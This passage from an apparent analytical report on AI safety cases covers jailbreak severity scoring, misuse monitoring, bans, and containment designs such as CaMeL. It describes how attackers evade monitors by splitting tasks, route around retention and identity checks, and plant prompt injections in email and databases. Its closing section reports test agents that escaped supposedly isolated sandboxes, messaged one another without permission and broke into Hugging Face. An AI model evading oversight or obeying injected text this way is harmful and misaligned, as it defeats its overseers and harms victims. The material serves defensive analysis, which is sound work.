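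Scores also go out of date quickly. Because open-weight models catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks within months, a jailbreak that gives attackers new capabilities in June could give them none by the following January, even if nobody has fixed it. A safety case that relies on this comparison should list the models and tools in the baseline, with their dates, and report how each performed on the same tasks. The developer also needs to repeat the comparison when it upgrades its own model, because the gap may reopen.

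### Several narrow jailbreaks together

Anthropic considers narrow jailbreaks less severe because most serious attacks take several steps, and a narrow technique helps with only one of them. But an attacker with enough narrow jailbreaks can cover all the steps, even though each jailbreak could score low on breadth. If an attack needed five kinds of blocked help, and each new jailbreak opened one of the five at random, the attacker would need about 11 jailbreaks on average to get all five.

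The attacker would still have to connect the steps. Earlier models could find individual flaws, but Mythos stood out because it could combine several into a complete attack without human help. Narrow jailbreaks leave that work to a person, as when the Amazon researchers turned Fable 5's patches into test scripts by hand. The need for this manual work protects better against novices than against professionals, who know how to combine the parts.

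Under the draft scale, an assessor may raise the level of a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other open findings, but only if the assessor knows about those findings. A developer knows only about the jailbreaks that people report to it or that it detects itself, and an attacker can use different companies' models for different steps of an attack.

### Who assigns the score

On this scale, a developer would grade reports about its own model. Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks to several companies, and Gleave of FAR.AI say companies have a reason to understate severity, since they like to boast that their models withstand outside testing. Confidentiality agreements make this worse because they often prevent finders from showing their evidence to anyone else. Such an agreement might even lower the discoverability score on the CJS scale.

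Whether an attack counts as a jailbreak can depend heavily on who grades it. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, Anthropic told Kovacs that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. That is a sensible test of severity, but using it to define a jailbreak lets the developer leave out of the count any bypass it judges harmless.

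Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria and let independent experts hear appeals. For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them and notify every affected company. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software security since 1988.

CNAS would have the government judge how much a successful attack unlocks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and score it on four axes of their own. One is whether the jailbreak works over a long task as well as in a single message, which the CJS scale does not score separately. Testing across models would give officials the baseline they lacked in June.

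A government assessor may not be neutral either. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. An official dismissed Moussouris, whose review favoured Anthropic, as a "radical Democrat". An independent body would be better placed to judge than either side, if it had access to the models and the expertise to test them.

Resilient Cyber adds a criticism from ordinary software security, which has used CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10, for about two decades. Such a score doesn't account for where the software runs, yet the same jailbreak matters far more in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. US federal agencies recently stopped using CVSS scores to set deadlines for fixing flaws, partly for this reason. Resilient Cyber would rather build on AIVSS, a broader scoring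 system for AI vulnerabilities from the security foundation OWASP, which its author helped to found.

The CJS scale does not seem to have become a standard. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported it but were still calling on other developers to join, and to extend the work beyond cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating also includes capability gain and ease of use, so the industry may be settling on similar criteria. But agreed criteria would not have resolved the dispute in June, because the draft sets no level at which a government should withdraw a model. Anthropic has promised only to start deploying countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases.

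### What the margin costs

A wide safety margin makes a model less useful to people with harmless questions. Resilient Cyber's author was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when a classifier handed the conversation to Opus 4.8. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that patients, students and doctors would get answers from a weaker model. It says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

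Anthropic loosened this filter on August 7, 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model. The company rewrote the rules that define harmful content, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on them with advice from experts. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now usually get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model (Claude Opus 5 at the time of the change), so professional biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for much of their research.

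It is hard to tell from the 85% whether the filter has become weaker. In the simple model above, a retrained classifier may give harmless requests lower scores and leave the scores of harmful ones unchanged. Fewer users are then blocked, but a harmful request still needs as good a disguise as before to get through. If the developer instead raises $\tau$, the margin $h - \tau$ shrinks and a weaker disguise is enough. Anthropic says its classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It checked that harmful and dual-use research requests still generally trigger the classifier, but it gives no rate. A red team could test whether the filter is weaker by trying the same disguised harmful requests on the old and new versions.

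This matters more in biology than in the Amazon case, because Anthropic cannot argue that other models offer the same capabilities. Its own tests indicate that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere. A jailbreak that reached those capabilities would have a high $g$ even if it was narrow. For such a model, the claim that attacks unlock little holds only as long as every jailbreak stops inside the margin.

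## Detecting and stopping misuse before it causes harm

Someone who gets dangerous help from a model usually still has work to do before they can hurt anyone, so the developer may have time to step in. The monitoring argument depends on that time. Shah and colleagues define monitoring as detecting attempts to reach dangerous capabilities and responding so that the people involved cannot use any access to cause severe harm.

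Suppose a clock starts when a user first gets harmful help. Let $T_D$ be the time until the developer notices, $T_R$ the further time until its response takes effect, and $T_H$ the time until harm occurs. The argument needs

$$T_D + T_R < T_H.$$

All three times vary from project to project, so a safety case has to estimate how often the inequality holds for the attackers in its threat model, because averages can hide failures. If a developer notices nine projects in ten within two days and never notices the tenth, the inequality fails one time in ten, however fast the response. The one-month response that Clymer and colleagues assume for their weapons chatbot covers only $T_R$.

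### Delay counts only after the alarm

Guards at nuclear sites face the same problem. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a lecture from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, states the principle of timely detection, which requires guards to respond in less time than the intruder still needs to finish after first being detected. The critical detection point is the last point on the intruder's route where an alarm leaves the guards enough time to respond.

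Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, turned this into a calculation that fits on a programmable pocket calculator. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. It gives the probability of interruption $P_I$, which is the chance that guards arrive before the intruder has finished. For a route with $n$ sensors,

$$P_I = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\prod_{j<i}(1-d_j)\Big]\,d_i\,c\,r_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the chance that sensor $i$ detects the intruder, $c$ is the chance that the alarm reaches the guards, and $r_i$ is the chance that guards who respond to that alarm arrive in time. The bracket is the chance that every earlier sensor missed the intruder.

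A training exercise in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) follows a saboteur who climbs a wall and a fence, breaks into a reactor building and sets explosives next to plutonium. The whole route takes 320 seconds. The guards need 146 seconds on average, less than half of that, yet they interrupt the saboteur only 54% of the time. The exercise then improves the site step by step:

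| Site | Critical detection point | Time left after it | $P_I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards need 146 seconds | Run to the reactor building | 164 seconds | 0.54 |
| Guards need 90 seconds | Vehicle doors | 104 seconds | 0.88 |
| Two more minutes of delay at the plutonium | Last inner door | 165 seconds | 0.99 |
| An extra sensor on the inner fence | Last inner door | 165 seconds | 0.99 |

The first result is so poor because the saboteur spends the first 144 seconds passing sensors that each have a 1% chance of detecting the intrusion, so those seconds barely help the guards. Guards who set out when the first good sensor raises the alarm have 18 seconds to spare on average, but because both sides' times vary, they arrive in time in only about 64% of cases. The extra fence sensor in the last row adds nothing, since the site already detects the saboteur early enough.

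The seven hours an expert spends looking for a jailbreak help a monitoring argument only if the failed attempts alert the developer. An attacker who copies a jailbreak from a forum, or develops it on a different account from the one used for the harmful project, gives the developer no such warning.

Sandia also separates interrupting an intruder from neutralising one. EASI calculates only the probability of interruption, $P_I$. The effectiveness of the whole system is $P_I \times P_N$, where $P_N$ is the probability that the guards defeat the intruder once they arrive. If a developer interrupts 90% of harmful projects but half of the people it bans return and finish their projects, its effectiveness is 45%. Aragon calls neutralisation very difficult to measure, and lists mock attacks, computer simulations and expert judgement as ways to estimate it.

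### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best documented test of the inequality on an AI service is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

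Anthropic's account does not say when the campaign began. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, covered a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing at which Anthropic's Logan Graham testified. According to that coverage, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign to September 2025, which is consistent with that timing. Detection and investigation together therefore took up to about 24 days, although the group lost access to some accounts sooner. The true time would be longer if there was earlier activity that Anthropic could not confirm.

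The break-ins took hours. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database. For the organisations that lost data, the inequality failed by a wide margin. It may have held for other targets, but Anthropic does not say how many intrusions its bans cut short. A safety case claiming that no data would be stolen would have failed here, but one claiming only that a campaign would be stopped before it got through 30 targets might have held.

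The group had told Claude that it worked for security firms and was testing defences. Its software also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Its sustained activity eventually led to its detection, with thousands of requests at peak and several per second. A more patient group could have sent fewer requests, but its attacks would have taken longer. Monitoring can therefore help even when it catches nobody, because attackers who slow down to avoid it lengthen $T_H$.

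Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams. Banning the Claude accounts could not keep intruders out of those networks, so the response included warning the victims.

### Keeping records, and customers who keep theirs private

Detection starts with logs. A developer that stores requests and answers can connect a user's activity this week with their activity last month, and can search old traffic when it learns of a new technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such search, in which the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm.

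Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their requests or answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but nobody can later review a series of harmless-looking requests to see how they fit together.

A case from May 2026 shows how attackers exploit zero-retention services. An Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application about the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The proposed research would have altered how well the virus spreads and evades immunity. Investigators found that such requests normally went through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform hid the requests' content by using a zero-retention service. After Anthropic banned the associated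 accounts, the platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero retention.

Aragon requires timely detection along every path an intruder might take, and the same applies to an AI service. A developer cannot rely on showing that it monitors 95% of its traffic, because the attackers may be in the other 5%. The safety case needs a separate argument for each route where data is not retained. One option is to withhold the most dangerous capabilities from customers who do not allow data retention. Anthropic now judges that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires both retained data and checks on who the user is and where they work.

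### Flagging a request and catching a project

Shah and colleagues list three ways to detect misuse: classifiers that score how harmful a text is, tools that read the model's internal activity, and people who audit its output. Automated flagging can cover all traffic, and even a weak flag can be useful if a harmful project takes many requests.

Suppose a monitor flags each harmful request with a chance of 30%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flag in $n$ requests is

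$$1-(1-0.3)^n.$$

A project that needs 20 requests gets flagged 99.9% of the time, but one that needs only 2 gets flagged 51% of the time. If the attacker can send five more requests before the developer responds to a flag, the flag must come within the first 15 requests to stop the longer project, which happens 99.5% of the time. The two-request project is finished before the developer can respond.

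The calculation for 20 requests depends on independence, and attackers have every reason to break it. Suppose that 70% of attackers have a technique that beats the monitor every time, while the monitor flags everything the other 30% send. The average flag rate is still 30% per request, but the monitor now catches only 30% of the 20-request projects, the same as for projects with 2 requests. In general, if $q$ is the flag rate for a particular attacker's technique, the share of projects caught is

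$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^n\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attackers. This is never higher than the figure one gets by putting the average flag rate into the first formula. A developer that reports only a rate per request has therefore calculated the best case. It should report how many complete projects its monitor caught, and how early.

The 2026 cases give reasons to doubt independence. One Iranian actor used free Claude accounts to build spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did worse when the actor split the work into smaller sessions. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so a monitor that read them one at a time could not have detected the deception or the payment scheme,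 even after reading a hundred more.

### A hundred thousand false alarms

Because almost all traffic is harmless, even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If a service has 100 million conversations a day and 10 are dangerous, a monitor that catches all 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day, or 10,000 for every real one. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days.

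Developers reduce this load by checking in stages. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens the traffic and passes some of it to a larger language model. Google DeepMind's probes did at least as well as one of its smaller language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending 8% of traffic to that language model produced fewer errors than using it for everything.

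Suppose a second stage in the invented service clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 9 of the 10 dangerous conversations. Reviewers then get about 1,000 false alarms and 9 real ones a day, which ten or eleven people could handle. The second stage misses one dangerous conversation a day, and any review backlog adds to $T_D$. The developer could also wait until an account has several flags before anyone looks at it. That would remove most false alarms if they were spread randomly across accounts, but they probably recur for the same biologists and security researchers.

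Human reviewers are still worth their cost because they can weigh context. In the chikungunya case, the classifier had already blocked the request. Investigators looked further because civilian researchers had planned the work for a military institute, and they found the platform behind it. An automatic block alone would have left the platform running unnoticed.

The published evidence for flagging and review consists mostly of successes. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. It used what it learned to update its classifiers and probes. Nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed. Some detections also depend on luck or outside help. For example, Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from an investigative group.

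Only one of the operations in Anthropic's 2026 report, a case of a rival lab copying a model, used its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. The safeguards may keep attackers away, or Anthropic may have failed to detect those who got in.

A developer could measure its misses by hiring people to carry out imitation projects on ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring staff. This would be the equivalent of Sandia's mock attacks, and would show how many projects the staff catch and how long the staff take to catch them. By the rule of three, if the staff caught all 30 planted projects in time, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. The testers would also need to use techniques that the staff had not seen.

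### Bans and identity checks

A ban takes effect immediately, but it stops an attacker only until they regain access. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days, and within weeks was continuing to develop the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Both the operator and Alibaba had far more resources than the novice in the weapons example, who might find it harder to get a new account.

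The value of a ban depends on how long the attacker takes to return. Suppose a project needs 60 days of access and the developer bans each account after 10 days. The attacker then needs six accounts, with five gaps between them. If getting a new account takes 3 days, the project takes 75 days instead of 60. If getting one takes 30 days, the project takes 210. The number of accounts banned doesn't measure this delay, so a safety case should report the time attackers take to return.

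Identity checks are meant to lengthen those gaps. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer suspends a suspicious user, then warns them and finally bans them. It also requires users to prove their identity through a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system, so that a banned user cannot simply register again. Evidence that these checks work comes from testers who try to get around them.

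Criminals have already found ways past identity checks on other services. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group whose bots solved the puzzles meant to keep bots out of exchanges and online marketplaces, completed automated identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later. The group also lured people to imitation websites that relayed a real identity check, then took over the session once the victim was verified. An AI developer that relies on similar checks should test them against both methods.

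An attacker with a stolen API key, the credential a program uses to reach a model, does not need an account. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using a program that switched between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. The campaign covered 42 organisations, and the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of them. In such a case, the developer has correctly verified the identity of an innocent customer, and has to notice that the customer's key is being used differently.

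Resellers also make it harder to monitor misuse by account. One account that Anthropic investigated relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. A monitor that treats each account as one person would mix up these customers' projects and lose track of any customer the reseller moved to another account.

### Reports to authorities and patches

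Reporting misuse to others can prevent harm that a ban cannot. A developer can warn a company whose network an attacker has entered, tell another lab that the same person is using its model, or give the police what they need to identify someone. In the dating-app case, Anthropic informed the other AI companies whose models the studio was using. An arrest would also do far more than a ban to keep an attacker from coming back. However, there is little evidence that reports prevent harm. Anthropic often says that it passed information on, but this doesn't show that anyone prevented harm as a result. A developer that relies on the authorities should record how quickly they respond, because that time is part of $T_R$.

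When a developer patches a jailbreak by training its classifiers to recognise it, the jailbreak stops working for everyone, including users the developer has never identified. To find jailbreaks early, the developer described by Clymer and colleagues pays people who report them. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops below what a novice might pay.

A developer will struggle to show that its patches work if testers rarely find jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer make many variations of each jailbreak the testers do find and give each one to a different tester. If the testers can quickly get their versions working again after the patch, the developer has only blocked a particular wording. The results would measure how long a patch takes and how long it lasts.

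### When there is too little time or nothing to watch

Some attacks are too fast for this chain of people and procedures. The 2026 cases include break-ins that took two to three hours. In one, criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another case, they stole more than 2,100 sets of login credentials, covering more than 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. A review the next morning would be too late for the first attack and would catch the second only partway through. For attacks like these, the developer needs automatic responses that take effect within minutes, and has to accept that false alarms will interrupt some legitimate work.

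If a single answer is enough to cause harm, detecting misuse within minutes is too late. The monitor then has to catch the request before the model answers, which makes it a filter, and the developer again has to argue about how hard it is to get past. The monitoring argument is strongest for slow projects such as laboratory weapons work, where an attacker may need months and many sessions with the model.

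After a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot monitor what people do with their copies. For those copies, $T_D$ has no upper limit, the developer has no accounts to ban, and users can refuse patches. The developer may still learn of misuse from the news or from a victim, but it cannot cut off access to the model. It therefore cannot make the monitoring argument for a model with published weights, even if it monitors its own hosted version well.

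Attackers can also combine monitored and unmonitored models. After the bans, the chikungunya platform sent biology requests to other, more permissive models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic noticed, the system was running on the service's own computers with local models. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the system kept running.

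Monitors are often language models themselves, and Clymer and colleagues note that attackers can jailbreak them too. A disguised request that gets past the main model may also get past its monitor, which matters when a developer counts the two as separate defences. Monitors do have one advantage over filters because they can work silently. An attacker whose request is blocked knows at once to try something else, whereas one whose requests succeed may not know that a reviewer is reading them. To keep the monitoring secret, the developer has to let some harmful answers through.

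Tools that read a model's internal activity might be harder to fool with clever wording, because they do not rely only on the text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but as of December 2026 it does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. A safety case can count them as an additional way to detect misuse, but it needs another way to catch what they miss.

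## Limiting what a compromised model can do

A developer can also assume that the attacker already controls the model. The containment argument starts from this assumption and shows that permissions, isolation and checks outside the model bound the damage. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of action sequences that these limits permit, and $h(a)$ is the harm from a sequence $a$, the worst a compromised model can do is

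$$H_{\max} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} h(a).$$

The argument assumes that attacks always succeed, so this formula does not include the attacker's skill, budget or patience, and the developer does not have to estimate how often attacks succeed. The developer does have to know which actions the limits permit and how much harm those actions could cause. This is easier for an agent with a short list of tools than for a chatbot whose only action is to answer.

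### An assistant that obeys a stranger

Suppose an office manager asks an email assistant to summarise today's messages from a caterer and send the summary to a colleague, Omar. One of the messages is from an attacker posing as the caterer, and it includes a line telling the assistant to find the staff payroll file and email it to an outside address. The containment argument assumes that this prompt injection works.

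Without limits, the assistant can read the whole mailbox and write to anyone, so it sends out the payroll file. The attacker could just as easily have asked for every message. The assistant could also request a password reset from another service and forward the link, so the damage could spread beyond email.

Now suppose a small program sits between the model and the mail server. It lets the assistant read only the last 30 days of mail and send at most 20 messages a day, all to colleagues. The program only checks each recipient's address against a list and counts messages, without judging whether a message is suspicious. The assistant can no longer send the payroll file to the outsider, however persuasive the injected text is. But it can still tell Omar that the caterer has a new bank account and, if the payroll file is in recent mail, send it to 20 colleagues.

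### Simple controllers for complex ones

Safety engineers were pairing untrusted parts with simple trusted ones long before language models existed. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity". One of his examples is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more painkiller after surgery. Nobody can verify how the patient will behave, but the pump has to be safe regardless.

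In another example, engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not change, add or delete any, and then check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

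It is hard to check whether a flight command is the right one, so the Simplex architecture checks only whether the command leaves the system in a state from which a simple controller could recover. Let $S$ be the set of safe states, and let $R$ be the recovery region, the smaller set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system inside $S$. In state $x$, a monitor passes on the complex controller's command $u$ only if the predicted next state $f(x,u)$ is still in $R$. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. A system that starts in $R$ therefore stays safe whatever the complex controller commands, as long as $f$ is accurate. The Boeing 777 uses the same idea. Its main controller is new and complex, but the aircraft should stay within the limits that a second controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

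*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers and to update running systems safely. *S3A* (2012) applies it to malware that has infected the complex controller, a case close to that of a compromised model. Automated driving uses a similar structure, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls Doer/Checker/Fallback. The doer proposes an action, the checker allows it or intervenes, and the fallback provides a safe alternative. For controllers that use machine learning, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the controller's authority without trying to verify the whole controller.

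Sha lists three properties engineers still have to verify. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must act in time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults the engineers have assumed. For the email assistant, this means the model cannot edit the list of permitted recipients, and the program checks each message before it leaves. The fallback is easier than in an aircraft, because the assistant can just not send the message.

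The checker also has to be small, because proving software correct takes a lot of work. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core of about 10,000 lines, whose proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. The paper argues that a checker for self-driving cars should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions, and that a conventional checker cannot do all three. For example, it needs complicated software to tell a snowflake from an obstacle, and that software is hard to verify. The paper proposes that the main controller select sensor readings that show the road is clear, and that a simple checker confirm them.

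An email checker has the same problem when it has to understand language. Comparing an address with a list takes a few lines of code, but deciding whether a summary reveals a secret probably takes another language model, which an attacker may also be able to fool. Containment is therefore strongest for rules that a program can check without understanding the text.

### Separating instructions from data

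Fixed permissions have to cover everything the assistant might need to do on any day. Because it sometimes needs to email colleagues, it has that right even while it reads the attacker's message. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, narrows the assistant's actions to those that the current request calls for. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it uses two language models and an interpreter, which is the software that runs a program:

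1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches today's messages from the caterer, gets a summary of them and sends the summary to Omar.
2. The quarantined model reads the messages and writes the summary. It has no access to tools that could send mail or open files.
3. The interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against security policies before every use of a tool.

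The injected line reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows it, the program has no step that opens the payroll file, and nothing in the email can add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted information, such as the user's request, determines the possible sequences of tool use.

Untrusted data can still affect which of the planned steps the program takes. If the office manager had asked the assistant to confirm the booking only at a price below 1,000 dollars, a message with a false price could trigger the confirmation. The security policies deal with a different problem, in which the plan is legitimate but an attacker supplies data it uses. For example, if the office manager asks the assistant to send the guest list to the address in the caterer's message, the attacker can supply that address. A policy can stop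 the assistant from sending the list if the recipient has no right to read it.

For the original request, the three set-ups compare as follows:

| What the injected line asks for | No limits | Permission limits | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the payroll file to an outsider | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Send the payroll file to colleagues | Succeeds | Succeeds for up to 20 a day | Fails |
| Put a false bank account in Omar's summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Can succeed |

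### What CaMeL costs and where it breaks

The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with prompt injections in the material the agent reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was substantially more secure on it than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Two of the simpler defences change only the text the model reads, by marking the untrusted parts or repeating the user's request after them, so they still depend on the model to ignore the attacker's instructions.

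CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because the planning model has to write its program without seeing any of the data. A person who finds a spreadsheet attached to a caterer's message can change their plan, but the planning model has to anticipate the attachment when it writes the program. It also needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so someone has to write fuller tool descriptions. CaMeL is also slower because its programs are longer than an ordinary agent's tool calls. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower on AgentDojo than defences that only filter or rephrase text.

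Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in the guarantee when several agents work together. Suppose one agent reads the office manager's mail, another sends messages, and a coordinator instructs both. All three use CaMeL. The coordinator never shows the summary to its own planning model, but it pastes the summary into its instruction to the sending agent. The sending agent treats the whole instruction as its user's words, so its planning model reads the injected line and may write a program that carries it out.

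In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents had to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to one person on Slack. A line planted in the database made the last agent also email the data to an outside address, although each agent on its own had control-flow integrity. The researchers prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if it includes a source of untrusted data and users can ask for a sufficiently wide range of tasks.

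Their successor, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries trusted instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and the other carries data, which that model cannot access. The interpreter enforces this separation by rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the example, the coordinator would write "send the attached text to Omar" and pass the summary through the data channel.

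Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on their multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past separate CaMeL agents exploited the gap between agents.

Zero successes in 949 attempts is, by itself, consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3% by the rule of three, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. No attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded without CaMeL either, although attacks in other tests have succeeded against every frontier model covered. The argument about multi-CaMeL's design is stronger evidence than the test, which mainly checks that the software follows the design. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the optional security policies, so their results do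 not show how well CaMeL stops an attacker from misdirecting data within a legitimate plan.

On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points from CaMeL and another 0.85 from multi-CaMeL. The loss may therefore keep shrinking as models get better at planning ahead, but even with these two models, a developer today would still give up roughly one task in seven.

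### Proving that the outer layer works

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the software around the models working as its designers intended. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) shows how to prove this for an agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions. The proof allows the model to return any action from a fixed list of types, in any order, so the result holds even if an attacker controls the model.

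For the email assistant, the list might be *read a message*, *send a message* and *stop*. Each action leads to an event, which may be that nothing happens because the framework rejected the action. The policy is a statement about actions, events and the state of the system. If $L$ is the list of permitted recipients, one policy is

$$e = \text{sent}(r, m) \;\Rightarrow\; r \in L,$$

which means that whenever an event $e$ sends a message $m$ to a recipient $r$, that recipient is on the list.

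The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. One is abstract and contains little more than the rules, while the other follows the working software closely. Moon and Varshney's theorem has two premises:

1. The abstract version obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. Every step of the detailed version matches a step of the abstract one, with the same action and a corresponding event, and if the abstract step obeys its policy, so does the detailed one.

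The detailed version then obeys the policy at every step, whatever the AI does. The proof goes step by step through the sequence. The two versions start in matching states, and the second premise ensures they still match after each action. A further result extends this guarantee to the real world, but only if every outside effect of the running system corresponds to an event in the detailed version.

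Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal agent framework with four types of action. They proved that an agent can read only files in its own workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. They checked the proofs with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Language models wrote most of the formal descriptions and proofs, which would make the method much cheaper than it was for seL4, at least for small frameworks. Nobody has yet shown that it works for large commercial frameworks with dozens of types of action.

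### Three conditions on the guarantee

Moon and Varshney call their guarantee universal because it covers every action the AI can choose. The guarantee still depends on conditions, each of which a safety case has to support separately.

The specification has to be correct. A proof that the assistant writes only to people on the list does not prevent a leak if the list includes a former employee whose mail goes on to a private address. A safety property can also be true only because it covers nothing. In one of Moon and Varshney's comparison runs, the language model that wrote the specification could see the program's code, and it left a field empty because the template did not fit the program. The safety property covered only what was in that field, so it was true whatever the program did. The specification passed all three automatic quality checks, and so did the final proof. The equivalent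 in the email example would be a proof that every recorded recipient is on the list, in a system that never records recipients.

The framework has to check every action. If the assistant can also create calendar entries, and the calendar emails an invitation to each guest, a check on the *send* action misses those invitations. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend a sandbox underneath the framework. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach on the computer and network. They warn that if the permitted actions include a general command line, the guarantee is no stronger than the limits on that command line.

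Moon and Varshney's theorem applies to a deployment only if it matches their mathematical description of the framework. The theorem does not cover hardware faults, timing or flaws in the operating system. A configuration change can also create a mismatch, for example if an engineer temporarily allows all recipients and forgets to change the setting back.

### Test environments that were not isolated

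In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models had reached the internet from test environments the companies believed were isolated. The companies were testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with some or all of the usual safeguards off. A containment argument has to hold whatever makes a model misbehave, so it makes no difference that no outside attacker had taken over these models.

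OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the more serious case. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software, which could reach the internet. During training in May, an agent got online through this service. Agents also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and by July 8 agents were online again. Over the next few days, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and obtained limited private data.

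A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests, nearly eight weeks after the first unintended internet access. One internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know its significance. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data. It has since introduced more isolated sandboxes and restricted internet access.

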